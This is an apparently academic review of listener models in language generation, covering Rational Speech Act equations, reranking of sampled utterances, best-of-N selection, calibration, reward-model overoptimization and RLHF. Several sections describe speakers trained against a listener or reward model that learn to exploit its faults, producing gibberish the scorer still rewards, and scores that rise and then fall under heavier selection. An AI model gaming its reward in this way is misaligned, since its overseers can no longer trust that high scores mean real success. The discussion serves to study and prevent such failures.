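# Listener models in language generation: how they rank utterances, how they are learned and how they are checked

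## What a listener model is and how it ranks utterances

A listener model predicts what a listener will understand or do on hearing an utterance. A speaker, whether a person or a program, can use one to choose what to say. The speaker comes up with several possible utterances, predicts how the listener would interpret each, and says the one most likely to be understood as intended. Researchers have built this step into programs that caption images, write directions, translate, summarise and hold conversations. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) surveys much of that work.

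The step matters when a speaker has several true things to say and the listener will understand only one of them as intended. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, give an example of a reference game, a task in which a speaker describes one of several objects so that a listener can pick it out. Here the speaker must describe one of two similar drawn scenes, the target, to a listener who sees both. The speaker could truthfully say "the owl is wearing a hat" or "the owl is sitting in the tree". Only the target has a tree in it, so only the sentence about the tree is much use to the listener. A captioning program that learned from single pictures with single captions has no basis in its training for preferring the tree to the hat, because it never saw a target alongside a competing picture.

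The difference between the two owl sentences belongs to pragmatics, the study of how context contributes to meaning, whereas semantics deals with literal meaning. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) quotes the linguist Gerald Gazdar's rough formula that pragmatics is meaning minus truth conditions. The owl sentences fit this formula because both are true and they differ only in what they do for a listener. Context can also lead a listener to a meaning far from the literal one. Fried and colleagues point out that "It's nice out today" may be an invitation, a comparison with yesterday or, in bad weather, irony. The textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* opens with someone who hears "Can you pass the salt?" and passes the salt, although the question is literally about physical ability.

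The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says. Under his cooperative principle, people in conversation work together towards a communicative goal and assume that others are doing the same. Grice divided the principle into maxims that require speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A listener can then reason backwards from the words to what a cooperative speaker must have meant. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the steps for the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". Saying "all" would have told the listener more, so a cooperative speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all the cookies would have said so. Assuming the speaker knows how many Alex ate, the listener can conclude that Alex did not eat them all. The maxims proved hard to turn into a working program because they overlap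 and leave much unspecified. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, keep Grice's broader idea that talking is a form of rational action, but replace the maxims with a single quantity for the speaker to maximise.

This kind of cooperation uses theory of mind, the ability to represent what another person knows, believes or intends. Even the owl game requires a little of it, because the speaker knows which picture is the target and must remember that the listener doesn't. For this reason, *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2023) calls a listener model a theory-of-mind listener. The term is too strong for some of these models, which can be as simple as a table of which words are true of which objects.

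### The Rational Speech Act equations

Rational Speech Acts (RSA) is a family of probabilistic models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012 and reported an experiment in which people's bets came close to the model's predictions. The basic version has three layers. The equations here follow *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021).

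At the bottom is a literal listener, L₀, who hears an utterance u and assigns a probability to each possible state of the world s:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

P(s) is the probability the listener gave to state s before hearing u. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true of s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products are divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The literal listener therefore rules out every state in which u is false and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to P(s). Degen describes this listener as a dummy component. It ties the calculation to the literal meanings of words and is not meant to describe how people listen.

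Next comes the pragmatic speaker, S₁, a speaker that chooses utterances by their predicted effect on a listener:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

The expression in brackets is the utility of saying u when s is the case. Utility rises with the probability that the literal listener infers s from u. It falls as the cost C(u) rises, which can represent the length of the utterance, the difficulty of retrieving a word, or anything else that makes u harder to produce. The rationality parameter α controls how strongly the speaker favors utterances with higher utility. At α = 0, the speaker picks utterances at random. At α = 1, if C(u) is the same for every utterance, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener infers s from it. As α goes to infinity, the probability that the speaker chooses the utterance with the highest utility approaches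 1.

The pragmatic listener, L₁, reasons about that speaker using Bayes' rule:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

A state gains probability if a speaker who had it in mind would probably have said u.

Scontras and colleagues work through a game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker says "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", all of which take equal effort to say, and the listener initially considers each object equally likely. If the speaker means the blue circle, a literal listener picks it with probability 1 on hearing "circle" and 1/2 on hearing "blue", which is true of two objects. At α = 1 the speaker therefore says "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time. If the speaker means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are each true of two objects, so the speaker says each half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" knows the speaker would say it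 with probability 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle, and so gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

| Word heard | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | blue square 0.5, blue circle 0.5 | blue square 0.6, blue circle 0.4 |
| "square" | blue square 0.5, green square 0.5 | blue square 0.6, green square 0.4 |
| "circle" | blue circle 1 | blue circle 1 |
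| "green" | green square 1 | green square 1 |

The listener's interpretation depends on α, the cost of each utterance and prior expectations. Raising α from 1 to 5 makes the speaker say "circle" for the blue circle about 97% of the time, so a listener who hears "blue" assigns probability 0.94 to the blue square. If α stays at 1 but "circle" has a cost of log 2, about 0.69, its utility falls to that of "blue". The speaker then uses the two words equally often for the blue circle, and a listener who hears "blue" again considers the two blue objects equally likely. In the original game, a listener who thought the blue circle more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square would still choose the circle after hearing "blue".

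The speaker in this calculation need not be a person. Gvoždiak argues that RSA suits predictive systems such as language models better than Gricean theory does, because RSA describes optimisation, whereas Gricean theory relies on assumptions specific to humans that fit these systems badly.

### Reranking a sample of utterances

The speaker in the game has only four words to score. Ordinary language has no known, fixed set of utterances, and Fried and colleagues count RSA's reliance on such a set among its main limitations. A vocabulary of 20,000 words yields about 10⁴³ strings of ten words, and the formula for S₁ sums over all of them. Searching for the single best string, without the sum, is hardly easier. In Andreas and Klein's system, the listener model scores a description as a whole, and the score does not break down into contributions from separate words, so no efficient algorithm can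 assemble the best sentence from its best parts.

The usual way round this is a base speaker, a model that proposes candidate utterances before the speaker consults any listener model. An ordinary image captioner or language model will do. Its proposals make up the candidate set, the finite list of utterances from which the speaker chooses. Reranking then goes as follows:

1. Sample N utterances from the base speaker, given what the speaker wants to convey.
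2. Run the listener model on each one and record the probability that the listener recovers the intended meaning.
3. Output the utterance with the highest score.

Zhao and colleagues use the procedure to generate walking directions for a route through a building. The base speaker writes several candidate instructions. One might send the walker past the stairs and out to the porch, and another across the living room and through the doors on the far side. The listener model, a program that follows instructions, carries out each one in simulation. The human walker receives the instruction whose simulated walk came closest to the intended route. The method delivers the best possible utterance only if that utterance is among the candidates and the listener model ranks it first.

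A larger N makes it more likely that the list includes a good sentence. When Andreas and Klein varied N, the success rate in the reference game was 66% with one sample, 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000, so the last tenfold increase added only two points. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) also reports steady gains from more candidates. It uses a guessing game in which the speaker gives a clue for a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. For example, "early winter" might be the clue for 75 on a scale from hot to cold. A language model generates 32 alternative clues, and the same kind of model acts as the listener and weighs them.

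The list of candidate utterances can also be expanded over several rounds instead of sampled once. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026), a language model proposes descriptions of the target and judges whether each is true of each object on view. A fixed rule then computes the share of wrong objects that each description excludes. If no description excludes them all, the language model adds a detail to the best ones and the cycle repeats, up to five times. Over three case studies, the language models were reliable at proposing alternatives, but as evaluators they did better on intuitive judgements than on theoretical or formal ones. This unevenness is a drawback for reranking, which relies heavily on the evaluation.

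### How much say the base speaker gets

The procedure above scores candidates by the listener model alone. Zhao and colleagues derive it from a fuller formula, in which e is what the speaker wants to convey, L is the listener model and S_base is the base speaker:

S_prag(u | e) ∝ L(e | u) · S_base(u | e)

An utterance scores well here if the listener would probably understand it and a speaker would probably say it. This score is the RSA speaker in another form. If α is 1 and the cost of an utterance is −log S_base(u | e), so that less probable wording has a higher cost, the exponential in S₁ equals this product. *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning* (2020) defines cost this way, one segment of the caption at a time.

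Andreas and Klein put a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the two terms:

score(u) = S_base(u | e)^λ · L(e | u)^(1−λ)

With λ = 1/2, the candidates rank in the same order as under the plain product. With λ = 1, the listener model has no influence. With λ = 0, the score is L(e | u) alone, which Zhao and colleagues apply to their N samples. The base speaker still has some influence because it generated the candidates, but this influence weakens as N grows and the sample includes more unusual sentences.

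Some invented numbers for the owl scene show how the choice of score changes the winner.

| Candidate | Base speaker | Listener model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the owl is wearing a hat" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| "the owl is sitting in the tree" | 0.015 | 0.95 | 0.014 |
| "tree tree owl tree" | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.000001 |

Ranking by the base speaker alone selects the hat, while ranking by the listener model alone selects the gibberish. Ranking by their product selects the sentence about the tree, as does any λ between roughly 0.005 and 0.69. Andreas and Klein introduced the weight to avoid such gibberish. A learned listener model is imperfect, so a search for its highest-scoring strings may find some that draw exactly the right response from it but look nothing like human language. A small weight on the base speaker guards against this with little downside, at least where the base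 speaker itself writes good English.

### Where the listener model comes from

In the game of coloured shapes, the modeller writes the listener model by hand, as a table showing whether each utterance is true or false of each shape. This is impractical for photographs or buildings, so most systems learn the listener model instead. Andreas and Klein trained a neural network on ordinary captions, without any examples of people playing reference games. Training raised the probability that the network, given a caption, would choose the picture it belonged to over another picked at random.

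Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, get a listener by turning a captioner around with Bayes' rule:

L(w | u) ∝ S_base(u | w) · P(w)

Here w is a picture, either of a red bus or of a bus in another colour, and the possible captions are "bus" and "red bus". The captioner uses each caption half the time for the red bus and always uses "bus" for the other, so a listener who hears "bus" should give the red bus a probability of 1/3. A speaker who uses this listener at α = 1 says "red bus" for the red bus with probability 3/4, against 1/2 for the captioner alone. A simpler way to get a listener is to prompt a large language model. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, the prompt asks the model to guess the number from the clue.

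### Choosing, steering and training

Reranking is the simplest arrangement: the listener model ranks a sample of complete sentences from the base speaker. The two models can come from different developers, since the listener model needs only the text, but the result can never be better than the best sentence in the sample.

A speaker can also use the listener model while building a sentence. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues do this one character at a time. At each step the captioner assigns probabilities to the next character, and the program raises the probability of characters that point towards the target picture before adding one to the caption. It chooses among about 30 characters at each step, whereas a word-by-word system chooses among about 20,000 words and a system that scores whole captions has an astronomical number to consider. The listener's probabilities over the pictures carry forward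 from step to step, so once the caption has made the target clear, later characters have less need to be distinctive. The method finds captions that reranking would miss. In 66% of the cases where its caption identified the picture and the captioner's ordinary one did not, its caption was not among the captioner's 50 most probable. However, the method only approximates a speaker who weighs whole captions, and the listener model has to judge fragments such as "a re".

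The last use of a listener model is as a training reward. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) show a speaker three images of coloured shapes and have it describe one, the target t. Training adjusts the speaker to reduce the loss −log L(t | u), which is small when the listener model gives the target a high probability. After training, the speaker writes its description in one pass, without sampling candidates or consulting a listener. However, the speaker also learns to exploit faults in the listener model, and thousands of rounds of training are far more likely to find such faults than a choice among ten candidates is. When given a large vocabulary, the speaker came to produce nonsense that its training listener still interpreted correctly. A speaker's departure from ordinary language as it is trained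 to satisfy a listener model is called language drift.

### Overconfidence and held-out listeners

Language drift is possible because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives in use. Reranking involves a milder distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues trained their listener models on instructions written by people, then used them to grade instructions written by a program, which may differ a good deal from the human ones.

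How much harm this does depends on calibration, the match between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated listener model gives a picture a probability of 0.9, that picture is the right one about nine times in ten. Given a string unlike anything in its training data, such a model would spread its probability evenly over the pictures. The single neural listeners that Wang and colleagues tested instead gave near-certain answers to nonsense. Such overconfidence moves strange candidates to the top of the ranking, though it would leave the order unchanged if it applied equally to every candidate.

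One remedy is an ensemble, several models trained separately whose predictions the speaker averages:

L(t | u) = (1/n) · [L¹(t | u) + … + Lⁿ(t | u)]

Separately trained listeners tend to agree about familiar sentences and disagree about odd ones. If three listeners are given gibberish and each assigns all its probability to a different picture, the average gives each picture 1/3, and the gibberish earns no reward. Wang and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated than single listeners. They also tried a substitute that needs less compute, running one network many times with random parts switched off, but it did not help.

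A researcher needs a held-out listener to find out whether a chosen utterance works on listeners other than the model that ranked it. A held-out listener is a model or human that played no part in training the speaker or choosing its utterances. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues trained their captioner on one half of their training data and the listener that graded it on the other half, so that the captioner had no access to the listener that graded it. Fried and colleagues recommend using a grading model that is unlike the system under test, and using human listeners wherever possible. The same advice applies to a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. Researchers can use a simulator to train or test a system, but one that was used to train a system is no longer a held-out listener for testing it.

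## Theory: when the ranking picks the right utterance

Reranking finds the utterance that the real listener is most likely to understand only if the base speaker proposes it and the listener model ranks it first. Zhao and colleagues treat these conditions as separate abilities, search and ranking. A speaker that searches badly has only poor sentences to choose from, however well it ranks them, and one that ranks badly may discard the ideal sentence after proposing it. To diagnose a weak system, Zhao and colleagues raise one ability to human level, leave the other unchanged and measure how much the results improve. When they did this with people following directions, ranking was much the weaker ability.

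Search failures become rare as the list grows. Usually, any of several sentences would be good enough. Let q be the probability that a single sample from the base speaker is one of them. A list of N independent samples contains none with probability (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.02, that probability is 82% for 10 samples, 36% for 50 and 5% for 150. Ranking failures are harder to get rid of, because a longer list also gives the listener model more chances to be wrong.

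### A language model as its own listener

An ordinary language model has no separate listener model, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it behaves like a speaker that uses itself as one. Such a model usually produces its output with a decoding algorithm that looks for a highly probable sentence. A second speaker could draw N samples from the same model, add the decoded sentence to the list and output whichever sentence is most probable under the model. If the decoded sentence is more probable than all N samples, the two speakers produce the same output. The argument therefore assumes that the decoded sentence is usually more probable than every sentence in a small random sample. In the three direction-writing models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the decoded sentence was more probable than all of 10 samples in 70% to 90% of cases.

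Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, reaches the same conclusion without that assumption. If S(u) is the probability the model gives to utterance u, the utterance with the highest S(u) also has the highest S(u) × S(u). One can read the first factor as the base speaker and the second as the listener model. Nguyen calls the resulting speaker trivial, but finds it useful to think of a language model as two parts that developers can improve separately. "Bounded" refers to the speaker's limited computing power.

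The second factor is a listener model only in a weak sense, as the owl scenes from the previous section show. Suppose a captioner gives "the owl is wearing a hat" a probability of 0.02 for either scene. It gives "the owl is sitting in the tree" a probability of 0.015 for the target and almost 0 for the other scene. Bayes' rule turns this captioner into a listener that gives the target a probability of 1/2 given the hat caption and nearly 1 given the tree caption. Multiplying these by the captioner's probabilities for the target gives 0.010 for the hat caption and about 0.015 for the tree caption, so the tree caption ranks first. Squaring the captioner's probabilities instead gives 0.0004 for the hat caption and 0.000225 for the tree caption, so the hat caption ranks first. The rankings differ because only Bayes' rule accounts for how often the captioner would use the same words for the other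 scene.

In *Bounded-rational theory of mind for conversational implicature*, Kiselyov and Shan propose programs in which a speaker uses the same machinery to interpret other people's utterances and to predict how those people might misinterpret its own. On their account, speakers avoid complicated wording because it might be misunderstood.

### What an imperfect ranker costs

Let T(u) be the true probability that the listener understands u, and let the listener model's score be T(u) + e(u), where e(u) is its error. Call the best candidate on the list b and the chosen one c. The chosen candidate has the highest score, so T(c) + e(c) ≥ T(b) + e(b). Rearranging gives

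T(b) − T(c) ≤ e(c) − e(b)

The speaker loses at most the amount by which the listener model overrates the chosen candidate c plus the amount by which it underrates the best candidate b. If no error is larger than ε, the loss is at most 2ε. For example, with ε = 10 points, a sentence that works 80% of the time and one that works 60% of the time could both score 70, and picking the wrong one would lower the success rate by 20 points. An error that is the same for every candidate cancels out. If the best candidate leads all the others by more than 2ε, the listener model will rank it first.

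This bound covers the worst case. To find the average case, suppose that among the candidates for a given target, scores and true success are jointly normal with correlation ρ. True success then splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it does not:

T = μ + ρ·τ·z + w

Here μ is the average success of the candidates, τ is their standard deviation, and z is the score measured in standard deviations from its own average. The remainder w averages zero whatever the score. Reranking picks the candidate with the highest z, and the expected value of the highest of N standard normals is a known number, m_N. The expected gain over an average candidate is therefore

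gain = ρ·τ·m_N

For N = 10, m_N is 1.54. If τ is 20 points, a perfect ranker (ρ = 1) gains 31 points and one with ρ = 0.5 gains 15. A ranker puts two randomly drawn candidates in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is two thirds for ρ = 0.5.

David, O'Connell and Yang (1977) studied this kind of selection in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*. They tabulated an item's expected rank on one measurement when it is picked by another, correlated one, and found that large-sample formulas need only small corrections even for short lists.

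Reranking can beat an average candidate and still do worse than the system's default output, such as the sentence its decoding algorithm finds. If the default output is 10 points better than an average candidate, reranking 10 candidates helps only when ρ exceeds 10 / (20 × 1.54), or about 0.32, which corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly.

| N | m_N | Gain, perfect ranker | Gain, ρ = 0.5 | ρ needed to beat a default 10 points above average |
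|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 11 points | 6 points | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31 points | 15 points | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 50 points | 25 points | 0.20 |

The formula overstates the gains from long lists because it uses a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, while success rates cannot exceed 100%. It still shows that reranking needs variety among the candidates. If τ were 5 points instead of 20, even a perfect ranker would gain only 8 points from 10 candidates and would do worse than the default. The correlation must also hold among candidates for the same target. A listener model might accurately predict which routes people get lost on but be unable to predict which description of a given route is clearest. Its scores would then correlate well with success across a whole test set but be useless for reranking.

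### The right order and the right probabilities

Much of the theory of reranking comes from work on reward models, which predict how highly people will rate a language model's response. In that field, best-of-N sampling means drawing N responses and returning the one with the highest predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this uses the reward model as a reranker. The same mathematics applies when the score comes from a listener model, but the experiments on reward models measure ratings or correct answers instead of understanding.

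Best-of-N compares candidates only with one another, so only the order of their scores matters. Scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 lead to the same choice as scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. A listener model can therefore be badly calibrated and still rank candidates perfectly.

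Calibration matters again when the speaker combines the listener model's score with something else. In the previous section's table, the tree sentence had a higher product of the two models' scores than the hat sentence. If the listener model had given the tree sentence 0.60 instead of 0.95, that score would still have been higher than the hat sentence's 0.50. But the base speaker's scores were 0.015 for the tree sentence and 0.02 for the hat sentence, so the products would be 0.009 and 0.010, and the hat sentence would rank first.

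The same thing happens when a speaker averages the scores of several listeners. Suppose two listeners give sentence A 0.60 and sentence B 0.50, and a third gives A 0.01 and B 0.99. The averages are 0.40 for A and 0.66 for B, so B wins because of the third listener's extreme scores. If the third listener had still favored B but given A 0.45 and B 0.55, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.52, and A would win.

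If a listener model is overconfident only about unfamiliar utterances, rescaling its scores cannot correct the ranking, because an unfamiliar utterance and an ordinary one may have the same score but very different chances of success. Correcting the ranking requires some other sign that an utterance is unfamiliar, such as disagreement within an ensemble or a low probability from the base speaker.

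### Why longer lists favour overrated utterances

A candidate can reach the top of the list because it is good or because the listener model overrates it. Suppose that the score equals true success plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, half of a candidate's lead over the average score is then noise. With 10 candidates, the winner scores about 44 points above average but is only about 22 points better. With 100 candidates, the figures are 71 and 35. The overrating grows with the number of candidates, but so does the real gain, so under these assumptions a longer list still leads to a better choice on average.

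Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the general version of this result and then measured something worse. Human ratings are expensive, so they had a large reward model stand in for the human judges. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its judgements and then did the ranking. As N grew, the large model's score for the chosen responses rose at first and then fell. The curve followed

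R = d·(a − b·d), with d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

where a and b depend on the ranking model and d measures how far selection shifts the output away from the base model's usual responses. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using lists of up to 1,000 responses, then found that it also predicted results for lists of up to 60,000. Since independent normal noise cannot produce a fall, they put it down mainly to responses unlike those the ranking models had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, a reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

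A small share of overrated candidates is enough to make the success rate rise and then fall. Suppose 99% of a base speaker's output is ordinary sentences, which have an average success rate of 50%, τ = 20 points and ρ = 0.5. The other 1% is gibberish, to which the listener model always gives the top score. A person who hears the gibberish can only guess among four pictures, so they are right 25% of the time. These invented figures give the following results.

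| N | Chance that the list contains gibberish | Average success of the chosen utterance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 62% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 25% |

A test on randomly drawn utterances would barely register the fault, because it affects only one in a hundred.

Gui and colleagues give an exact formula for the effect of N. Arrange everything the base speaker might say about a target from the lowest score to the highest, and let v run from 0 to 1 along that line. If Q(v) is the average true success at point v, the expected success of the chosen utterance is

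V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(v)·N·v^(N−1) dv

As N grows, the factor N·v^(N−1) puts more weight on the top of the line. At N = 64, roughly the top 1% holds half the weight. Therefore, V_N can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, and a fault confined to the top 1% has little effect until N approaches 100.

The shape of the errors determines how Q behaves near the top. If the errors are normal and independent of true success, the choice keeps improving towards the best utterance available. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the gain levels off. If the errors have heavy tails, with occasional huge mistakes, extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality and the chosen utterance is only average. The worst case is when errors are largest on bad utterances. Most of the highest scores then belong to bad utterances, and the choice can be worse than a random pick.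 Listener models may well have such errors, given how they treat gibberish. In one simulated failure, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

It is less clear how often real reward models fail this way. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few failures, all in code generation. However, each prompt had only 32 responses, and they prove that no finite pool can rule out a decline at larger N. They also tested up to 256 answers per mathematics problem. The clearest failure came when one reward model scored the answers without seeing the questions. The best N fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy at N = 256 was 6 percentage points below its peak. The drop largely disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual input format, so the missing question alone does not explain it.

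### What best-of-N can guarantee

The 2ε bound requires a limit on the error for every candidate, but nobody can check every sentence a base speaker might write. A developer can instead measure the average error on a sample. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what that average guarantees.

From here on, let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores over the base speaker's output. Drawing N samples and choosing one can make any given utterance at most N times as likely as it was before. The mean squared error on the chosen utterance is therefore at most N·ε², and the average size of the error is at most √N·ε. If ε is 5 points, this limit is 10 points with 4 candidates and 50 points with 100. The whole bound, without constants and logarithms and with success on a scale from 0 to 1, is

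loss ≲ C/N + √N·ε

C measures how poorly the base speaker covers the good utterances. If we compare against a speaker that says only good-enough things, in the same proportions as the base speaker, then C = 1/q, or 50 when q = 0.02. Raising N reduces the first term, which corresponds to search, and increases the second, which corresponds to ranking. The terms balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a loss of order (C·ε²)^(1/3).

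These formulas describe how the loss grows in the worst case, and they are too loose to give the right N for a particular system. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same information can guarantee a loss smaller than about √C·ε, and that in some cases best-of-N cannot get below about ε^(2/3) for any N. With ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε. Best-of-N does better in the simple case where C = 1/q, because the search term then shrinks exponentially with N, just as (1 − q)^N does. With a well-chosen N, the loss is then within a logarithmic factor of √C·ε. In practice the speaker may have no way of knowing the right N, which can differ between prompts.

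Other selection rules make the choice of N less delicate. Huang and colleagues set a threshold, weight each candidate by how far its score exceeds it, and draw at random according to the weights. This sets a fixed limit on how much more likely any utterance can become, however many samples the speaker draws. The guaranteed bound on the loss is of order √C·ε and does not grow with N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a simpler rule that samples from the base model's responses whose scores pass a threshold. It also shows that plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when the goal is to win head-to-head comparisons rather than to achieve a high average reward.

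Another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are poor for unusual responses, so they subtract its error from the reward as a penalty. On school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N with a small language model peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1%. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy dropped from 17.3% to 1.7% with ordinary best-of-N and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Ranking by the penalty alone reached 22.1% on those tasks at N = 512, so including the reward model lowered accuracy there. The weight that Andreas and Klein put on the base speaker's probability serves a similar purpose.

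More training data for the ranker also makes longer lists worthwhile, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the same picture as the correlation formula, in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution. A reward model in their theory learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses. It has evidence about at most 2M responses, so the best it can do is find the best relevant one among them. With σ for the standard deviation of true quality and p for the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

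σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

For best-of-N, K is log N − (N − 1)/N. Once K exceeds the logarithm on the right, increasing N no longer raises the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and lists of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gain each ranking model achieved rose with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this curve explained at least 97% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, so a developer who starts with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

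### Training a fast speaker on a slow listener's scores

Reranking consults the listener model every time the speaker says something. Nguyen argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, does the equivalent work in advance. In this method people rate or compare responses, a reward model R learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model to earn more reward. A common version penalises the model for moving away from the original language model S₀:

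maximise E[R(u)] − β·KL(S ‖ S₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model S departs from S₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this expression is

S(u) ∝ S₀(u)·exp(R(u)/β)

This is the pragmatic speaker of the previous section, with S₀ as the base speaker and exp(R(u)/β) in place of the listener model. It is slow because sampling from it exactly requires scoring every possible utterance. Training produces a fast speaker that approximates it and generates an utterance in a single pass. Nguyen compares the two speakers to Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. *CRAFT* (2026) extends the framework to several speakers that each have only part of the information.

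A fast speaker that imitated the slow one perfectly would still repeat the reward model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues approximated the slow speaker directly by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses for each prompt, and the slow speaker's best gains grew with M in the same way as best-of-N's did. The penalty is not a reliable safeguard either. Gao and colleagues found that in their training runs it had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true reward available at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

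The derivation works for any function R, so it cannot establish that a reward model is a listener model. If the reward were log L(z | u), the log probability that a listener recovers the intended meaning z from u, the match would be exact, and 1/β would correspond to RSA's rationality parameter α. Real reward models predict approval instead. Nguyen connects approval to recovering the intended meaning by treating a request such as "write a concise, faithful summary" as that meaning, so that a reader who thinks the summary is concise and faithful has recovered it.

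This definition leaves out much of what a listener does. A listener in a reference game does not know the target, whereas a rater usually knows what the response is supposed to achieve. A rater who sees the target scene and judges captions for it could reasonably approve of "the owl is wearing a hat", which is true and well written but does not help someone choose between the two scenes. Nguyen recognises part of the problem. A reward scores an utterance against one intention and does not show what else a listener might infer, so the speaker cannot tell from a grade of 6 out of 10 whether a summary is too long or inaccurate. The reward also does not cover what people later do because of the utterance, such as cooking from a recipe that turns out to be harmful.

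Raters can also prefer the utterance that a listener is less likely to understand. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) analyses language models with a theory of polite speech, in which a speaker giving feedback balances being informative, being kind and making a good impression. Suppose a poet has written a weak poem and would understand the verdict with probability 0.9 from "this needs another draft" and 0.3 from "what a lovely start". A listener model scores the first three times as high. If raters' liking for kindness multiplies the second score by four, the scores become 0.9 and 1.2, and training favours the sentence that the poet is more likely to misunderstand.

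Nguyen's reading therefore holds to the extent that people prefer what they understand, and the correlation formula roughly estimates how much is lost when they do not. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.8 with raters' preferences, and those preferences correlate at 0.5 with understanding. If the two sources of error are independent, the scores correlate at 0.4 with understanding, and reranking 10 candidates gains 12 of the 31 points available. Testing on new raters would not reveal the shortfall, because their ratings would also measure preference.

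## Experiments on how people choose and interpret words

Psychologists have tested whether human speakers choose words as if simulating a listener, as RSA describes, and whether human listeners draw the inferences such a speaker relies on. Most of the tests are small games in which the experimenter controls what both parties can see and say.

### Bets on words and objects

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, showed people three objects that varied in two respects, such as colour and shape. The 745 participants, recruited online in the United States, each gave one answer. A speaker group of 206 people saw one object marked and divided 100 points between two words for it, such as "blue" and "circle", to show which they would use. A listener group of 263 people were told that a speaker had used one of these words, and divided their points among the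 objects. The other 276 people did the same after being told that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. This third group's answers measured salience, meaning how strongly people expect a speaker to mention each object before any word has narrowed the choice. Frank and Goodman used salience as the listener's prior probability.

The predictions of the basic RSA model, with α = 1 and equal costs, correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and at 0.99 with the listeners'. The listener correlation was 0.87 without the easy cases, in which the word fitted only one object or did not fit the object at all.

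A correlation over many displays can hide what happens in the few where pragmatic reasoning makes a difference. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 2012 displays. The word fitted only one object in about a third of them. In about 40%, reasoning could not have settled which object the speaker meant. Only about 17% resembled the game with two blue shapes, in which pragmatic reasoning favours one object.

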